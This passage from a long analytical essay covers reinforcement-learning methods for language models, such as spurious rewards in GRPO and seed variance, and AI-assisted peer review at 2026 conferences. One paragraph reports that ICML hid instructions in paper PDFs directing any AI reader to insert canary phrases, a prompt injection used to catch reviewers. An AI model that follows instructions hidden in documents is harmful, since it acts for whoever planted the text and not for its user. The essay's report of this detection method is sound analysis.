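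|---|---|---|
| 49.4% (Shao and colleagues) | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| 64.3% (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| 69.0% (Liu and colleagues, no template) | 1.8 | 9.5 |

The comparison is rough, since a better prompt might have raised the final scores too. But it suggests that random rewards mostly got the model to show abilities it already had.

Shao and colleagues point to one such ability, writing Python code. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training, more than 90% of answers included code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have lifted the overall score only from 49.4% to 57.6%, so the more frequent use of code explains less than half of the gain.

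The upward and downward pushes from random rewards should cancel out, so it isn't obvious why they would strengthen any habit. The first version of the paper left this question open. In the revised version of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping. For a token with a probability of 90% and ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to push the probability below 72%, but the upper limit would be 108%, which is impossible. Clipping therefore blocks some downward pushes but no upward ones, so likely tokens become more likely.

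Others doubt that this is the main cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October 2026, describes two rival explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other explanation is that strong models can improve under random rewards regardless of clipping, since the clipping bias is very small and some models from other families also improve.

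*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, and links the effect to how varied a model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem, so the prompt matters even when neither the question nor the reward contains useful information.

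The cause is still unsettled, but a team that tests a new reward only on Qwen models and old benchmarks could report a large gain even if the reward were worthless. Many papers had reported only this kind of test. When Shao and colleagues tried two published methods on other model families, the gains often vanished.

### One comparison, three seeds

Differences between training runs can also mislead. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) proposed Cue-GRPO, which gives extra credit to correct answers that use an unusual approach. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Cue-GRPO and with ordinary GRPO, using three seeds, and tested each model on 90 AIME problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is right, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one right answer in 256 tries.

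| Seed | Pass@1, Cue-GRPO | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@256, Cue-GRPO | Pass@256, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3% | 8.4% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| 42 | 8.6% | 7.6% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| 123 | 8.2% | 8.7% | 46.7% | 44.4% |

The main results use seed 42, where Cue-GRPO beats GRPO on both single-try accuracy (pass@1) and success within 256 tries (pass@256). From that run alone, Cao and colleagues conclude that Cue-GRPO raises pass@256 without lowering pass@1. With the other two seeds, GRPO has the higher pass@1. Averaged over all three seeds, Cue-GRPO's pass@1 is 0.1 points higher, while GRPO's own pass@1 varies by 1.1 points between seeds.

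The lead at pass@256 holds for every seed, which fits the aim of the method. But the lead is two, three or four problems out of 90, and if the methods were equally good, all three seeds would still favor the same one a quarter of the time. Cao and colleagues published the results for all three seeds. If they had reported only seed 42, reviewers could not have told that the pass@1 gain was unreliable.

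### Quick corrections, slow changes

The papers by Liu, Hochlehnert and Shao and their colleagues reported problems with GRPO two, three and five months after R1's release, all before the Nature paper. The researchers could work this quickly because DeepSeek, Alibaba and many smaller teams had released their models, and often their code. Formal publication came later. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) lists *A Sober Look* as a paper at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, and *Spurious Rewards* was a poster at ICML in 2026, about a year after the preprint.

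Even so, the corrections came after teams had already trained many models with GRPO and published gains that later shrank or disappeared. Open release also favors methods that come with an impressive model, so a small team without one may still need the attention a conference brings.

By late 2026, "GRPO" had become a family of related methods. A common choice in research papers is DAPO, which changes several parts of the original:

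- It gives every token in a group equal weight, which removes the length bias within the group.
- It allows larger increases in probability than decreases, so that unlikely tokens have more room to grow.
- It skips groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong.

DAPO still divides by the standard deviation, so it keeps the difficulty bias that Dr. GRPO removes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates the three methods through that standard deviation. Some teams use only parts of DAPO. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, calls its algorithm GRPO but drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does. Plain GRPO was also still in use in August 2026, when Cao and colleagues used it as their baseline, including the division by the standard deviation.

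Value networks may come back into use as well. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write that PPO-style methods have "fallen out of favor" while GRPO and RLOO have become widely popular. They trained ordinary value networks of several sizes, ten times each, and found that larger ones were hardly more accurate and that results varied sharply between seeds. They propose a value model that reasons in words before estimating value, and in their mathematics experiments it outperformed both PPO and methods without a value network.

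These papers show what researchers use, which may differ from what large companies use. There seems to be no public count of the variants used to train models released in late 2026.

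## 2023 to 2026: record submissions and reviews written with AI

Conferences were growing very quickly when papers on GRPO and the later DPO variants reached them. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* by Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026). *PRAIB* (2026), a dataset of conference reviews, contains 4,931 ICLR papers from 2023 and 11,670 from 2025. ICLR counted 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. AAAI submissions rose from about 15,000 to more than 30,000 in one year, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* by Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026).

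ICML requires qualified authors to review so that it has enough reviewers. In 2026 its main-track reviewers wrote about five reviews each. The growth in submissions gave busy reviewers a strong reason to get help from a language model, though it had not clearly made decisions noisier by 2025.

### How many reviews involve AI

Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at several computer science conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. A commercial detector classified 15,899 of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews (21%) as entirely AI-generated, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* by Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026).

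A second detector, used in *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), flagged about 45% of the reviews from the same conference. This detector also reacts to edited text, and it flagged 39.5% of human reviews after a model had only polished their language. Much of the gap between 21% and 45% is therefore probably due to reviews that people wrote and a model edited.

DPO was reviewed in the summer of 2023, and GRPO spread without conference review, so AI-written reviews can have had little influence on the adoption of either. They matter more for later variants and re-tests. The comparison of eight preference losses by Gorbatovski and colleagues and *Spurious Rewards* both appeared at ICML 2026, where the organisers ran an experiment on AI use.

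### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. For 2026 it introduced a conservative policy, which kept the ban, and a permissive policy, which let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and related work and to polish text they had written. The permissive policy did not let them ask a model to assess the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

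Authors insisted on the ban for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers. The organisers chose 1,686 of the other 16,877 at random, applied the ban to them as well, and compared them with the rest.

| | AI banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
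| Reviews classified as human-written (sample) | 58.8% | 37.0% |

The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, but reviews were 7% longer when the conference allowed limited use of AI. Area chairs rated these reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and adjusting for length halved that difference.

The organisers also randomly assigned one of the two policies to each of 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either. On 940 papers that had reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5% longer, and area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

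After the review process ended, 1,486 reviewers and chairs answered an anonymous survey. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one prohibited use. They often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. The true rates may be higher, since the survey excluded people the conference had already caught.

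Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment measures the effect of the policy much better than the effect of AI. According to the detector, the share of reviews with AI text differed by only about 22 percentage points between the two sets of papers. If the policy affected scores only through such text, the effect of the text would be about 4.6 times the difference between the policies. That difference was 0.01 points, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so AI text could have raised a score by as much as 0.2 points. This upper limit is slightly more than the 0.16 points that Stelmakh and colleagues found for papers that cite their reviewer. The gap in AI use was much wider in the survey, which would lower the limit, but the survey included reviewers who had chosen their policy.

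Both policies also prohibited reviewers from letting a model judge the paper. Reviewers who did this anyway would probably have done it under either policy, so comparing the two policies can't show what effect those reviewers had. Equal average scores also don't show that decisions were equally noisy. If AI use raised some papers' scores and lowered others by the same amount, the average would stay the same, but the conference would accept different papers.

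To enforce the ban, ICML hid instructions in the PDFs for any model reading them to include two unusual phrases in its output. This exposed 398 reviewers who were also authors, and the conference rejected 497 of their submissions regardless of quality. An alignment paper could now be rejected because a co-author had broken the ban while reviewing another paper.

### AI reviews with a label

At its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. The system checked a paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, then criticised and revised its own draft. It could run code and search the web. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations. They took less than a day to produce and cost less than a dollar per paper, paid by OpenAI as a sponsor.

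Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses about individual reviews. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among reviewers and chairs, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

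The respondents chose to take part, and they knew which reviews came from AI. Every paper in full review got an AI review, so there was no comparison group for testing whether the AI reviews changed decisions.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports a more favorable result. The study used 124 drafts that university researchers had sent to a Harvard service for feedback before submitting them to journals. The service had paid experts well for 134 reviews, and most authors rated them highly. King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts. A model from another company compared the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing who had written which. The model and the editors both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts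 in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

This is strong evidence that a current model can give authors better feedback than a careful expert. But the service asked its reviewers to help improve drafts, not to decide which deserved publication. Turner (2026) makes the same distinction in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* and argues that publication decisions still need an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers.

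### Repeatable is not the same as right

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Auckland published *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), a study in which AI models scored 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other models did so for just over 30%. Voss concludes that AI review lacks basic reproducibility.

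That seems too harsh, because requiring ten identical scores is a strict test. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would pass for only 57% of papers (0.945¹⁰ = 0.57). Scores also stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. In the statistical model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to NeurIPS 2014, two human reviewers' scores typically differ by about 1.7 points.

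A repeatable score can still be wrong. Suppose a paper deserves a 5. If three human reviewers made independent errors of the size found in 2014, their average score would typically be off by about 0.65 points. An AI reviewer that gives the paper a 7 every time is off by 2, and running it again doesn't reduce the error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that AI judges scored essays very consistently but usually less accurately than trained human raters.

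AI reviewers are often too generous. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers judged the same 150 papers. Four rated at least 80% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the other two gave those ratings to only 7% and 17%. ICLR's acceptance rate that year was 27.4%.

Organisers can easily subtract generosity that is the same for every paper, as NeurIPS chairs have long done for human reviewers. Huang and Zhou (2026) tested such a correction in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. They had GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, score 11,513 ICLR papers from their titles and abstracts. It gave failing scores to only 0.5% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below the acceptance threshold. A stricter cutoff improved its decisions, but its ranking of the papers remained poor. Its scores correlated at 0.20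 with the human average, while a single human reviewer's scores correlated at 0.45 with those of the other reviewers. Newer models do better. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that AI review systems detected signs of a paper's quality with 66% to 83% accuracy, and that stronger models gave a clearer signal.

Errors that vary from paper to paper are harder to correct. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite 60 ICLR papers without adding experiments, and AI reviewers then scored them 0.45 points higher on average. Conferences allow authors to improve their writing with AI, so this rewriting breaks no rule. A team with a weak new preference loss could use it to gain an advantage over a team with a better one.

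### Finding errors, and missing omissions

AI reviewers do much better when the task is to find a definite mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 180 errors in 15 machine learning preprints. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81% of the errors, including 91% of the mathematical ones. The choice of model mattered most, and two small models trained on conference reviews found fewer than 3%. Humans can do badly at this too. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw.

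Missing information may be harder for AI systems to detect than other errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions of information from the paper.

Many papers on preference training don't report how many settings the team tried for each method. An AI reviewer might check the derivation perfectly and still accept an unfair comparison in which one method was tuned more than another, although organisers could tell it to ask how many settings were tried.

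### When reviewers share a model

Independent errors shrink when a committee averages its scores, but shared errors don't. If reviewers' errors have a correlation of *c* with each other, the average of *n* reviewers is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. In this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. Four such judges would be worth 1.7 independent reviewers, and even a hundred would be worth only 2.3.

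Baumann and colleagues ran their own AI reviewers, based on GPT and Claude models, on papers from ICLR 2026. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Some of the agreement between AI reviewers may reflect real qualities that people miss. But among the reviews that ICLR received, human scores predicted the final decisions better than the scores in AI-generated reviews did. That comparison favors the humans a little, because most papers had more human reviews to average.

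Gusev measured how often reviewers of the same paper raise the same problem. At ICLR, the overlap between two reviews rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added an average of 6.1 new problems in 2026 and 5.5 in 2027. On the same paper, two reviews that the detector flagged as AI text overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones.

AI may not have caused the whole rise. Overlap between unflagged reviews also grew, from 10.8% to 14.5%, though some of those reviewers may have used AI in ways the detector missed. Gusev used a language model to extract and match the problems, but results from three other models also showed a rise.

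If this continues, a new version of the NeurIPS experiment could find a lower flip rate just because the two committees shared a model's mistakes. In the Meta paper *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the design of the NeurIPS experiments with AI reviewers and describe their evaluation as reliable. Their result can't rule out shared errors, and they themselves want people to keep the final say.

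For authors, an error shared by AI reviewers would act like the length bias in AlpacaEval, because it would follow a paper from one conference to the next. But different models rank papers differently, with correlations between their rankings ranging from 0.15 to 0.66 in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*. Ratings also change with each new version. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), GPT-6 Sol placed a typical paper at the 65th percentile, while its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, placed it at about the 57th. A resubmitted paper may therefore face a different shared bias, so its chances depend partly on luck in which model is popular that season.

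### Familiar and unfamiliar methods

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI reviewers favor variants of a well-known method, such as DPO, over an unfamiliar approach. The closest evidence comes from *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which asked scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges did little better than chance at identifying which of two ideas a scientist had found more novel. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own.

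Huang and Zhou cite a related result in which GPT-4o-mini read the titles and abstracts of ICLR papers and rated how disruptive the papers might be. It did slightly worse than chance at picking out the 2% that other ICLR papers later cited most. A current model reading the whole paper might do better.

Gusev also cites a finding that AI-assisted ICLR reviews mention originality less often. This could help re-tests and minor variants of existing methods, which human reviewers may dismiss as incremental. A truly new training method could get less credit for its originality.

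### Reforms and what they might change

Some reforms target careless use of AI. In its retrospective on 2026, ICLR says it ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had classified as entirely AI-generated. It also rejected papers that cited nonexistent work, after at least three people had checked each case. These measures may remove some bad reviews and papers, but ICLR hasn't published a test of their effect on decisions.

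During ICLR's discussion period, someone leaked the identities of authors and reviewers. After reports of threats and collusion, ICLR reset all scores to what they were before authors responded and assigned new area chairs. A reset like this could have hurt the 2020 paper on learning to summarize, since one of its reviewers raised a score from 2 to 6 after reading the response. But the new area chairs could still read the discussion, and ICLR found that decisions followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. The NeurIPS 2021 experiment also suggests that losing the later scores adds little noise, because discussion barely increased agreement between committees.

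There is better evidence for helping reviewers improve their own drafts. In a randomized study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. Kim and colleagues report that this made reviews longer and, in a blinded evaluation, more informative. A more informative review might persuade authors to add a missing baseline, though that is a modest change to the process.

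ICML's author self-rankings could reduce noise, since they predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did. If a team ranks paper A above paper B but reviewers give A a 4 and B a 6, an area chair could look at A again. This would mostly help large groups that submit several papers at once, since an unknown team with one paper on a new training method has nothing to rank it against.

The contribution types at NeurIPS 2026 could matter more for re-tests if they lead reviewers to judge a careful comparison by different standards than a new loss function. However, NeurIPS still requires negative results to be surprising. No test of the contribution types' effect seems to be public yet.

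None of these reforms would have made much difference to RLHF or GRPO, which developers adopted because they could try the resulting models. For smaller methods, the most useful change may be AI review before a preprint goes online. The review can take less than a day, so authors could fix problems before any developer reads the paper. Zhao and colleagues report that an AI assistant checked papers against the NeurIPS 2024 checklist before submission, and that 70% of the authors surveyed revised their papers. Baumann and colleagues caution that authors could game that assistant.

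A more ambitious system could rerun the experiments. The AAAI system ran code to check calculations, but it did not retrain models. For preference losses on small models, retraining would often be affordable, since Li's 100 training runs cost about $90. An AI reviewer that retrained DPO with several settings and seeds could test whether the new loss still beats a well-tuned baseline, which is the claim that matters most to developers.
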